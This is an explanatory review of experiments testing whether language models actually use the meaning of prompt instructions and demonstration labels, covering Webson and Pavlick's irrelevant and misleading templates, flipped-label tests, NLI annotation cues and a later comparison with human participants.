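# Evidence that language models ignore the meaning of prompt instructions and demonstration labels

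## How experimenters test whether a model uses the meaning of a prompt

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. People use it by writing a prompt, the text they want it to continue. A prompt may contain an instruction, worked examples, or both, followed by the case that needs an answer. Since 2021, researchers have run a series of experiments to test whether the model does better because of what the instruction and examples mean, or whether other text of the same shape would work as well.

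People use instructions and examples to tell a model what they want. If the model gives good answers for some other reason, users may wrongly believe that it is following their instructions and examples. Webson and Pavlick (2021) saw this danger when they tested irrelevant and misleading instructions in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*

### How a model classifies text

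Most of the experiments use classification, where the answer comes from a short fixed list. The task is often natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The experimenter places each pair of texts in a prompt template, the fixed wording, including any instruction, that surrounds every input. The experimenter also chooses target words, usually "yes" and "no" for NLI, whose probabilities determine the model's answer.

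The model then reads the prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Webson and Pavlick count an answer as correct if the right target word has a higher probability than the wrong one, even if other words are more probable than both. For example, if the model gives "The" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.06 and "yes" 0.04, they count its answer as "no", although it would most likely have begun with "The" if it had been generating text freely.

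Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) still use this method in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, comparing the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" when the task is to judge a text's sentiment. The model can't give an answer outside the list, so nobody has to interpret a free-form reply. For arithmetic, which has no short list of possible answers, Farajidizaji and Raina let the model write a full response and take the last number in it.

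Given an input x, the model's answer is the label y with the highest P(y | x) in the label space C, the set of possible labels for the task.

This is zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains no examples. The alternative is to put demonstrations before the input. Each demonstration is an example of the task, made up of an input and a label. With k demonstrations, the answer is the label y for which P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x) is highest. If the model performs the task from these demonstrations alone, researchers call this in-context learning. The name can mislead, because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change.

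A base model has only learned to predict text. A plausible continuation of a question may be another question, so a base model may not answer what people ask it. Developers therefore train many models further on instructions paired with responses, which produces instruction-tuned models. In an example from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023), a question about the sentiment of the sentence "This movie is great" is paired with the answer "Positive".

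### One pair of sentences in four templates

Webson and Pavlick open their paper with the premise "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet." and the hypothesis "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." The premise does not imply the hypothesis, so the right NLI answer is "no". Here is the pair in four of their templates.

| Template | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Instructive | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Are we justified in saying that "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? |
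| Irrelevant | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? |
| Misleading | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Are there lots of similar words in "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"? |
| Null | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq. |

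An irrelevant instruction describes no task. A misleading instruction describes a different task, in this case comparing vocabulary. A null instruction contains no words.

Experimenters change a prompt's meaning while keeping its form, then test whether NLI accuracy changes. In their main comparison, Webson and Pavlick always put the premise first and the hypothesis last, and always used "yes" and "no" as the target words. They also added quotation marks and a question mark to the irrelevant templates, though the grammar didn't call for them, because the instructive templates had them and punctuation alone might improve accuracy. The null template, however, drops both the words and the punctuation, so a lower score there could come from the loss of either.

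### One film review task with four sets of labels

The same idea applies to demonstrations. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023), the paper that Wei and Zhou's post summarises, uses snippets of film reviews. Each snippet follows the word "Input" and its label follows the word "Output". The prompt ends with a new snippet and an "Output" with no label, which the model has to supply. The table uses five of the paper's snippets, with shortened labels.

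| Snippet | Correct | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charm, cultivation and devotion | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| falls flat as a spoof | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| trashy time | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| with purpose and finesse | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| *New snippet:* a light, fun cheese puff of a movie | *positive* | *no rule to apply* | *negative* | *bar* |

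The last row gives the answer that follows from the demonstrations above it. The columns differ in their input-label mapping, the rule that the demonstrations show for assigning labels to inputs. Random labels are drawn at random from the label space. Flipped labels swap the two classes, so that every good review is labeled negative and every bad one positive. Unrelated labels are words with no meaning for the task.

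In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, the best-known test of random labels, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) point out that demonstrations carry information besides the mapping from inputs to labels. Demonstrations also show what sort of text to expect, which labels are available, and that a label follows each input. Random and flipped labels preserve all of this, but unrelated labels replace the set of labels, which also removes the help that the meaning of a word like "negative" provides.

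That help comes from a semantic prior, the association between an input and a label word that the model learned in training. For example, a model trained on many film reviews can connect "trashy" with "negative" without a demonstration.

### Chance level, and how wrong random labels are

Accuracy is only meaningful when compared with the score a model could get by guessing. Random guessing scores 50% on average when there are two labels and about 17% when there are six. If one label is more common than the others, always choosing it scores higher than random guessing. In the main set of sentence pairs that Webson and Pavlick used, a model that always answered "yes" would score 52.7%.

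Small test sets blur the line further. Wei and colleagues scored each model on 100 examples per dataset to save money. Pure guessing on 100 two-label questions has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a single score of 55% is no evidence that a model can do the task. (Averages over several datasets are steadier.)

The same arithmetic applies to random labels, many of which are correct by chance, although "random" can be misread as "wrong". If an experimenter picks each label from a set of two with equal probability, each has a one in two chance of being correct. Min and colleagues normally used 16 demonstrations, so in a two-label task an average of 8 would have the correct label, and roughly four prompts out of five would have between 6 and 10 correct. All 16 would be wrong in about one prompt in 65,000. With three labels, the expected share of correct ones falls to a third.

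Random labels show no consistent rule, so they do not teach a false one. When there are only two possible labels, half of the random ones are still correct. Flipping the labels is a much more severe change. Wei and colleagues flip a growing proportion of them. At 0% the demonstrations are all correct, at 50% they are equivalent to random labels, and only at 100% do they consistently show the opposite rule.

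### Why an unchanged score is ambiguous

Suppose a model scores 70% on NLI with the instructive template and 70% with the sentence about zoning. It may be ignoring the instructions, so that the words between the premise and the hypothesis don't affect its answer. Webson and Pavlick note that this explanation can be tested, because a model that ignored the wording would score the same under every kind of template, including misleading and null ones.

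But the model may also have guessed the intended task. The prompt contains two statements, the second in quotation marks and followed by a question mark. Few questions would make sense in that format, and an obvious one is whether the second statement is true given the first. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, acknowledge that natural language inference (NLI) may be more intuitive as a "default" task than most. If so, the model could be able to use an instruction but not have needed one here.

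Demonstrations allow the same kind of guess. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, have useful names for the two possibilities. Task recognition is identifying a task already known from training. Task learning is picking up a new input-label mapping from the prompt. For a model that relies on recognition alone, they write

P(y | x, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

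On the left side of the equation, the model has the demonstrations as input-label pairs, while on the right it has the inputs and labels as two separate sets, with no record of which label belongs to which input. The equation holds if the pairing makes no difference to the answer. A set of film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and the model can then use its semantic prior to answer.

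A model may also score the same with different prompts because it is too weak at the task for any prompt to matter. If it scores 51% with both the instructive template and the irrelevant one, the result is not evidence about whether it uses instructions, because it wasn't doing the task well enough for a bad prompt to lower its score. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) raises the same concern about demonstrations, since incorrect labels can do little harm when a model can hardly do the task with correct ones. The paper therefore compares each task's score with that of random guessing. Experimenters can easily rule out this explanation by checking that the score with a good prompt is well above chance before they interpret a comparison.

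Ignoring and guessing are harder to tell apart, since both predict the same score.

### Conflict tests

To find out whether a model uses the meaning of a prompt, experimenters can run a conflict test, in which following the prompt and doing the usual task give different answers.

Another of Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates asks whether the text is French. For the Iraq pair, the answer to that question and the NLI answer are both "no", so you can't tell from the model's reply which question it was answering. The template about similar words does separate the two tasks. All seven words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, so a model that follows the instruction should say "yes", while a model that does NLI regardless should say "no". One reply is enough to tell which task the model is doing, provided it can do both.

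A misleading instruction is therefore a conflict test only if the instructed task and NLI have different answers on the items used. Webson, Loo and colleagues chose every item for their misleading instructions by hand so that the two tasks had opposite answers. They still scored responses against the NLI answers, so a low score on these items means the model did what the instruction said, the reverse of how accuracy is usually read.

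For demonstrations, experimenters run this test by flipping the labels. The next table gives deduced, not measured, scores for four idealised models on a balanced set of film reviews. Answers are always scored against the true sentiment, with "bar" standing for positive and "foo" for negative.

| What the model does | Correct | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only its semantic prior | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
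| Uses only the mapping in the demonstrations | 100% | about 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows a consistent mapping, and falls back on its prior if there is none | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cannot do the task | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With random labels, a model that ignores the demonstrations' mapping from inputs to labels gets the same score as one that would follow any consistent mapping. Unchanged accuracy therefore rules out only a model that depends entirely on the mapping. With flipped labels, the first model keeps its accuracy, while the second reverses its answers. Real models rarely fit either description exactly, but the same reasoning applies. A model with 80% accuracy on correct labels should fall to 20% if it follows the flip perfectly. A score well below 50% is hard to explain unless the demonstrations have changed the model's answers. A score of exactly 50% is ambiguous, because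 the model could be following the flip half the time or guessing in response to the contradiction.

Unrelated labels also separate the first model from the third, but they do so by making the prior uninformative about which label goes with which class. Pan and colleagues draw a new pairing of symbols and classes for every prompt, in case the model already associates a symbol such as "0" with one class. Unrelated labels cannot show whether the prior or the demonstrations have more influence when the two disagree.

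Conflict tests have a weakness of their own. In a two-label task there is only one wrong answer, and it is the same one that a model gives by following the contrary instruction. A model that is bad at judging sentiment will therefore look obedient some of the time when someone asks it for the opposite sentiment. Farajidizaji and Raina deal with this by running every input twice, under a standard instruction and under a contrary one, and scoring both runs against the original answer. They then keep only the inputs that the model got right under the standard instruction:

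failure rate = P(original answer under the contrary instruction | original answer under the standard instruction).

Suppose a model correctly judges the sentiment of 90 out of 100 reviews. When instructed to report the opposite sentiment, it still reports the true one for 27 of those 90. Its failure rate is 27/90, or 30%. The calculation excludes the 10 reviews it initially misjudged.

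## Webson and Pavlick's test of irrelevant and misleading instructions

By 2021, researchers had found that a model needs fewer training examples for a task if each example is placed in a sentence such as "Can we infer that ...?" Many supposed that the sentence works as an instruction. A person asked to label pairs of texts 0 or 1 would need many attempts to work out the task, but few or none if they first read a description of it. Webson and Pavlick tested whether models benefit from instructions in the same way. If they do, a model should learn faster with a good instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant one or none.

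### The templates, the data and the models

Webson and Pavlick wrote ten instructive templates for NLI, five irrelevant ones, and ten misleading ones, of which five were moderately misleading and five extremely so. The moderately misleading templates describe a task close to NLI, such as deciding whether the hypothesis is a paraphrase of the premise. The extremely misleading ones describe an unrelated task, such as deciding whether the text is sports news. The null templates put the premise and hypothesis side by side in either order, with four more versions for ALBERT, a model that can fill a blank anywhere in a text. The 31 templates and 13 pairs of target words gave over 390 possible prompts. Webson and Pavlick settled the wording before they looked at any scores, so they couldn't pick the templates that suited their argument.

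Webson and Pavlick mainly used Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a dataset of expert-annotated NLI pairs with two possible answers. They measured accuracy on its 277 validation pairs, so each pair accounts for 0.36 percentage points, and a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

The smallest model was ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, and the largest was GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion. T5, a general text model, came in sizes of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. T0 and T0++ are instruction-tuned versions of T5. T0 was trained further on more than 60 datasets rewritten as prompts, and T0++ on even more. Webson and Pavlick chose NLI because T0's developers had kept all NLI data out of this further training.

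The tested models date from 2020 to 2022, and current ones may not behave the same way. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as direct evidence about language models in general.

### What "few-shot" meant

In Webson and Pavlick's few-shot tests, only GPT-3 received the examples as demonstrations in its prompt, which is the usual meaning of "few-shot". They trained every other model on the examples, which changed its weights. They used between 4 and 256 examples (only 16 for the 11-billion-parameter models), all in the same template, and went through them 30 times, or 20 times for the largest of these models. They repeated this with four different draws of examples, using the same four for every model and template.

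Training like this can teach the model the task whatever the template's wording, because the labels show which answers are right. A good instruction can only help the model learn faster, so the comparison is of how quickly models learn with different templates.

Training can also make a model less sensitive to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single instruction, and then tested them with paraphrases of it. The spread of scores across the paraphrases shrank by about 54–71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but did not change reliably in the model with 8 billion. Choi used 10,000 training pairs, far more than the 256 examples in the RTE experiment, and all the instructions had the same meaning. The percentages therefore won't carry over, but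 training could explain some of the insensitivity in the RTE experiment.

Another choice probably inflated the scores for every template. From each run, Webson and Pavlick kept the version of the model with the highest validation accuracy and reported that accuracy, which was the best of up to 30 scores on the same 277 pairs. This may have inflated the scores of the bad templates most, since even if a model is near chance, one of its scores could be high by luck.

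### Accuracy by kind of template

The table gives median accuracy on RTE, in per cent.

| Model and number of examples | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, 32 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| T0 (3 billion), 32 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| T5 (11 billion), 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| T0 (11 billion), 16 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
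| T0++ (11 billion), 16 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3, 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

Webson and Pavlick report no practical difference between irrelevant and instructive templates for any model at any number of examples. This is accurate for ALBERT and the T0 models. It is less accurate for GPT-3, whose medians differ by 4.3 points, and for the 3-billion-parameter T5, which reached 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones after 128 examples. Neither gap was statistically significant in their tests, but neither is very small, and Webson and Pavlick say their argument depends on the gaps being very small, whatever the tests find.

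Whether irrelevant templates work as well as instructive ones also depends on punctuation. When Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation marks and question marks, ALBERT and the smaller T0 did much worse with irrelevant templates but no worse with instructive ones. So for these two models, an irrelevant sentence can replace an instruction only if the punctuation still presents the hypothesis as something in question, and the words of the instruction do help when the punctuation is gone. For T5, removing the marks made no difference with irrelevant templates and slightly improved scores with instructive ones.

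Misleading templates lowered accuracy somewhat, but the more misleading ones didn't always lower it further. T0 did better with moderately misleading templates, while ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5 did better with extremely misleading ones. Even the statistically significant losses were small. With 8 to 128 examples, the smaller T0's median accuracy was about 2 to 4 points lower with extremely misleading templates than with good ones.

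Null templates did worst overall. But after 32 examples, ALBERT learned nearly as fast with a null template as with the average instruction if the blank for the answer came between the premise and the hypothesis.

Instruction tuning seems to have made the models less sensitive in this setting to whether a template was instructive or misleading. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 7 points lower with moderately misleading templates than with instructive ones, while T0, at the same size, scored no lower. Webson and Pavlick call T0 "somewhat too robust" because its training raised accuracy even with prompts that describe a different task. T0 may also have had less to gain from a good instruction, since it was already near 80% after 16 examples.

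### Which differences were statistically significant

Webson and Pavlick also tested whether each model did significantly better with instructive templates than with each of the other kinds. These are their results for GPT-3, T0 and T0++.

| Model | Examples | Better than moderately misleading | Better than extremely misleading | Better than irrelevant | Better than null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
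| T0 (3 billion) | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0 (11 billion) | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| T0++ (11 billion) | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| T0 (3 billion) | 4–256 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0 (11 billion) | 16 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0++ (11 billion) | 16 | yes | no | no | yes |
| GPT-3 | 16 | no | no | no | yes |

In their text, Webson and Pavlick describe the models as more sensitive to instructions than these results show. They write that in the few-shot setting, each model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two misleading kinds. GPT-3 didn't, and neither did the smallest T5, for which they found no significant differences at all. Later they answer the objection that models ignore prompts by citing a consistent pattern in which instructive and irrelevant templates beat misleading and null ones. But for GPT-3, the only significant difference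 is with null templates, which lack the other templates' punctuation as well as their words.

However, a "no" in the table is weak evidence of insensitivity. After 16 examples, T0++ averaged 80.4% with moderately misleading templates and 80.3% with extremely misleading ones. Only the first average is significantly below the model's score with good instructions, because scores varied more with the extremely misleading templates.

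The GPT-3 row is the weakest evidence. To save money and stay within OpenAI's quotas, Webson and Pavlick ran GPT-3 only once per template, so the test compares ten scores with five. They also gave it different demonstrations for each test item, and could fit no more than 16 because of its limit on prompt length. With no demonstrations, GPT-3 matched its published accuracy only with the exact prompt its developers had printed. Every other prompt, including those with good instructions, gave chance accuracy. GPT-3 could barely do the task, so an instruction had little room to make a difference.

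### Accuracy with no examples

The zero-shot results avoid the problem of training on examples, but only the T0 models scored well above chance in that setting. The next table averages the accuracies that Webson and Pavlick list for each template.

| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (3 billion) | 65.7 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
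| T0 (11 billion) | 75.7 | 71.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| T0++ (11 billion) | 82.4 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 |

The gap between instructive and irrelevant templates grows from about 5 points to 13 with a larger model, and then to 25 with more datasets in the instruction tuning. Webson and Pavlick accept that T0++ is a positive result, and it is the only model for which all four comparisons were significant.

Webson and Pavlick put more weight on individual templates. With "Is this grammatically correct?" between the premise and the hypothesis, T0++ scored 78%. Its score with the proper instruction "Are we justified in saying that ...?" differed by only one pair out of 277. All the RTE sentences are grammatical, so a model that correctly answered the grammar question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% with a remark that inflections are annoying and that Middle English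 thankfully got rid of most of them. Webson and Pavlick find it hard to imagine a person doing so well with that prompt.

But these are the most extreme cases. The grammar question has the highest score of the five extremely misleading templates, and the Middle English remark has the highest of the five irrelevant ones. "Are we justified in saying that ...?" has the lowest score of the ten good instructions, whose median is 82%. With the remarks about zoning, non-Euclidean geometry and bonito flakes, T0++ scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing.

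T0++ may even have followed the instruction in one template, which asked whether the text was French. A model that answered this question correctly would say "no" every time and score 47.3%, and T0++ scored 48.4%.

Some of the misleading templates are also less misleading than they look. One of the authors labelled 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments, between 5 and 8 acceptable summaries, and one paraphrase. If every summary and paraphrase is also an entailment, a model that correctly answered the question about paraphrase would agree with the NLI label on 14 of the 30 pairs (47%), and one that correctly answered the question about summaries would agree on 18 to 21 (60–70%). T0++ scored 70% with the summary template, which is consistent with following the instruction, but its 76% with the paraphrase template is too high for that. The paraphrase result therefore seems to be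 as strong evidence as the grammar question that the model ignores the instruction.

### Changing the target words

All of these results came from prompts that used "yes" and "no" as target words. In a second experiment, Webson and Pavlick kept the template fixed and changed the target words. They tried six pairs similar in meaning to "yes" and "no", such as "agree" and "disagree", three arbitrary pairs, such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for no entailment, and three reversed pairs, such as "no" for entailment and "yes" for no entailment.

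The choice of answer words mattered far more than the template. After 32 examples with the template "Are we justified in saying that ...?", ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes"/"no" than with "no"/"yes". Changing the kind of template, also at 32 examples, moved its median by less than 10 points. With many of the arbitrary pairs, models struggled to reach a median accuracy of 60% even after 64 examples.

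Models could also do badly with target words that had the right meaning. They learned much more slowly with "agree"/"disagree" or "good"/"bad" than with "yes"/"no", and the gap closed only at 256 examples. Capitalization could also change which answer GPT-3 favored. For the same item, it often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but "Yes" a lower probability than "No".

Webson and Pavlick then compared a bad template that had good target words with a good template that had bad ones. The smaller T0 learned much faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" paired with "yes"/"no" than from "Based on the previous passage, is it true that ...?" paired with "cat"/"dog".

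The slow learning when "yes" and "no" are reversed is evidence that meaning has some effect. Both mappings use the same two words, so a model that didn't already associate "yes" with a true hypothesis should learn them equally fast. A model with that association learns the usual mapping faster because it has to unlearn the association to learn the reversed one.

However, the prior seems to be attached to the word "yes" alone, which the model treats as agreement with the hypothesis whatever the question in the template. If the model interpreted "yes" as an answer to "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?", the word would be unrelated to entailment and should work little better than "cat" as a label, but it worked much better.

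The comparison is a little unfair to the good template. "Cat" doesn't answer "is it true that ...?", and nothing in the prompt explains the code, so a person would also have to learn it from the examples. Webson and Pavlick argue that people would learn it quickly, and cite an experiment in which adults learning an arbitrary link between quantities and shapes reached 60% accuracy within 18 trials. They didn't test a template that explained the code. When they added hints that matched the target words, such as "True or false?", accuracy often fell.

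### Whether the models lacked competence or compliance

Webson and Pavlick assume that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and so conclude that models don't use instructions as people do. They hadn't tested people. When Webson and colleagues later did, people did badly with misleading instructions but not with irrelevant ones. Webson and Pavlick also accept that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, and discuss two ways someone could understand an instruction and still score the same without it.

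One possible explanation is a lack of competence, where the task is too hard for the instruction to help. Webson and Pavlick agree that this is a problem for zero-shot results from models without instruction tuning, and say they therefore concentrate on few-shot results, where accuracy is good. That reply is sound for ALBERT and T0 but weak for GPT-3, which scored only 61–65%. It also fails for their extra zero-shot test on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks the model what a pronoun refers to. They found no significant difference between instructive and extremely misleading templates on that test, but T0 scored exactly 63.46% on five of the eight misleading ones, which suggests that it was giving the same answer to nearly everything.

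A more radical version of the objection is that no model reasons about entailment at all. Models might instead rely on superficial cues, such as how many words the two texts share. An accurate description of NLI would then not help them, even if they understood it. Webson and Pavlick reply with preliminary results on HANS, a dataset in which such cues give the right answer for some pairs and the wrong one for others. ALBERT did reasonably well on HANS after training on a few RTE examples.

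Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, got a very different result with RoBERTa, a model of similar size. They trained it on 16 examples per label from MNLI, a large NLI dataset written by crowd workers. On HANS it scored 98.7% where the shortcut gives the right answer and 7.4% where it gives the wrong one. It judged, for example, that "The president advised the doctor" implies "The doctor advised the president". Webson and Pavlick used a different model and different training data, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make a preliminary test on HANS a weak defence.

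The other possibility is that the model ignores the instruction (a lack of compliance). Webson and Pavlick reject this because most of their models' scores varied with the kind of template, though this argument is weakest for GPT-3.

Webson and Pavlick also consider the possibility that a model takes account of the prompt but relies on cues in the data because that is easier than following the instruction. They answer that every template came with the same training examples, and therefore the same cues, so cues alone can't explain why some templates did better than others. This is right about the differences between templates, but it doesn't explain the high accuracy that good and bad templates share, much of which could come from cues. Webson and Pavlick suggest that features of the prompt interact with features of the data, as with punctuation. The meaning of a prompt might then affect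 which features a model relies on, even if the model never treats the prompt as an instruction.

A model might infer the intended task from the two texts and the punctuation, a possibility neither reading covers. It would then be competent, and an irrelevant template would give it no instruction to disobey. Removing the quotation and question marks hurt performance, which fits this explanation well.

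### How much of NLI a model can solve from cues

Researchers knew that NLI data contained cues to the labels before anyone tested prompts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced these cues to the way crowd workers write hypotheses. For example, a worker who had to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks wrote that she is "not" taking money for any of them. Negation is therefore a clue to the label, and a classifier can do well without seeing the premise.

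Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses without their premises scored 72% on other human-written items and 88% on items written by GPT-4. Memorized information can also act as a cue. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that models predict entailment more often when they classify the hypothesis as true based on their training, even when a random premise doesn't support it.

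Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured how much accuracy survives when the items no longer make sense. They removed all the nouns, among other changes, and tested eight recent large language models along with older ones trained for the task. To compare datasets they calculated

share retained = (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance).

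A model that falls from 90% to 70% accuracy on a two-label task, for example, retains half of its advantage over guessing. On MNLI, the models that answer without first writing out any reasoning retained 36–72% of that advantage without nouns. On ANLI, for which annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, they retained only 14–29%.

Because the models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text. Some imitated the style of MNLI, and others avoided its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight language models retained more on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested this way retained more on the cue-free items. Memorisation can't explain this pattern, because no model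 had seen the items before.

Two results from the same study suggest that cues do not explain everything in the 2021 experiment. First, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 47.7% on RTE, which is below chance, but 54.3% on MNLI, where chance is 33%. RTE therefore has fewer cues of this kind, although the eight language models still kept 17–48% of their advantage on it when the nouns were removed. Second, all eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact items without cues, so recent models can do NLI without these shortcuts.

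Cues remain a plausible partial explanation for the older models. A model that relies on cues can answer without a description of the task, and it can learn those cues by training on labelled pairs in any template.

### An illusion of instruction following

Webson and Pavlick end with a warning to users that applies whichever explanation is right. A prompt looks like a request to another person, so someone without technical training may take a sensible answer as a sign that the model understood and followed the prompt. They think this illusion can be "more pernicious than having no instructions at all", and it especially worried them because companies were starting to sell such models.

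On the grammar question, T0++ gave the right NLI answer for 215 of the 277 pairs. The right NLI answer is "yes" for only 146 pairs, so the model must have answered "no" at least 69 times. Someone who wanted to check the grammar would have received at least 69 wrong answers about grammatical text, each phrased as a direct reply to the question.

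## People given the same irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick had assumed, without testing it, that people do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. In 2023 they, Alyssa Loo and Qinan Yu gave people such instructions. Based on that assumption, they predicted that people's NLI accuracy would be higher with instructive templates than with misleading, irrelevant or null ones.

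### One question per person

Webson and colleagues reused 22 of the original templates with light edits: five instructive, ten misleading, five irrelevant and two null. They combined each misleading template with 5 pairs of texts and every other template with 12, which made 194 items. They chose the easiest and least ambiguous pairs they could, to measure the effect of the instruction rather than people's skill at NLI.

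In one item with an irrelevant instruction, the premise is a news report that Milan, home of the La Scala opera house, has renamed a square after the soprano Maria Callas. The remark about single-family zoning comes next, followed by the question "La Scala opera house is located in Milan, Italy"? The participant clicks "Yes" or "No". If the item is treated as NLI, the correct answer is "yes".

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person answered only one test item, since anyone who saw several might work out what the experimenters wanted. They then answered four control items, two with a misleading instruction to check whether they could do the task it described and two with an instructive template to check whether they could do NLI. Workers received no feedback and earned 50 cents, plus 10 cents for each correct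 answer.

Of the 597 people who responded, Webson and colleagues excluded 93 who finished all five questions in less than about 33 seconds, compared with an average of just over two minutes. If the exclusions were spread evenly across the templates, about 13 of the remaining people saw each misleading template and about 31 saw each of the others.

Four instruction-tuned models answered the same items with no demonstrations: T0++, from the original experiment, Flan-T5, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (June 2023 version). Flan-T5 is a version of T5 the same size as T0++, but unlike T0++, it was trained on NLI.

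### Choosing items that separate the two tasks

For the new experiment, Webson and colleagues picked only pairs for which the instructed task and NLI have opposite answers, which makes it a conflict test, unlike the original. The original experiment used misleading templates with ordinary RTE pairs, for which the two answers were often the same.

For example, one premise explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The instruction asks whether there are lots of similar words in the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer to that question is "yes", but the NLI answer is "no". For the question of whether two texts have the same meaning, the experimenters chose hypotheses that follow from the premise but mention only a side detail, so the answer to the question is "no" but the NLI answer is "yes".

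A weakness of the design is that, with most of the misleading templates, all five pairs have the same NLI answer. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100% with the question about meaning and 0% with the question about grammar, without doing either task. Totals over all ten misleading templates are more reliable than the score for any one of them, because a preference for "yes" roughly cancels out.

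### The scores

The table gives the median NLI accuracy, in per cent, across the templates of each kind. In the last column, a low score means the person or model followed the instruction.

| | Instructive | Irrelevant | Null | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 76 | 73 | 27 |
| T0++ | 83 | 71 | 79 | 60 |
| Flan-T5 | 92 | 54 | 50 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83 | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 71 | 67 | 30 |

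The results matched the prediction about misleading instructions but contradicted the one about irrelevant instructions. Webson and colleagues also count the prediction about null templates as confirmed, but the evidence is weak because the medians differ by only 5 points, and people scored 62% with one null template and 84% with the other.

### Irrelevant instructions barely affected people

People did almost as well with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. The best example is the remark about Middle English inflections, with which people scored 79%. Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person matching the 72% that T0++ reached with it. On the same items people saw, T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. Each template had 12 items, so the best and worst models differ by two items.

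A high score with an irrelevant instruction is therefore no longer evidence of a defect. Webson and colleagues now call this tendency in models "likely more a feature than a bug", reversing two of the researchers' earlier judgement.

They also write that all the models and people show similar patterns with irrelevant instructions but, going by the medians, people if anything coped better than the models did. Relative to instructive templates, people lost 2 points, T0++ and GPT-3.5 each lost about 12, GPT-4 lost 21 and Flan-T5 lost 37. Half of the pairs are entailments, so Flan-T5's median of 54% is close to chance, and its 83% with the Middle English remark is not typical of how it did with irrelevant instructions.

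The study's introduction helped people by telling them that each paragraph contained a yes-no question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a similar message. The irrelevant templates also put a sentence in quotation marks with a question mark after it, so someone who expected a question and had just read about zoning had little else to answer. The null templates have no such punctuation. Among the 238 people who best followed instructions in the control items, the median was 83% with irrelevant templates but only 66% with null ones. This punctuation may have helped them, as it helped two of the models in the original experiment.

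People and models may reach similar scores in different ways. In a small pilot with students, one participant who saw an irrelevant sentence in every item was confused by it, realized it was useless as an instruction, and guessed that the task was to check whether the final statement was consistent with the earlier ones. A model could get the same score from cues in the data without guessing what the task was.

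### Misleading instructions

People mostly followed the misleading instructions. Their median score on NLI was 27%, and they would have scored 0% if they had followed every instruction without mistakes. However, they gave the wrong answer about 22% of the time with instructive templates. If they had followed every misleading instruction but made mistakes at that same rate, they would have scored about 22%, close to their actual score.

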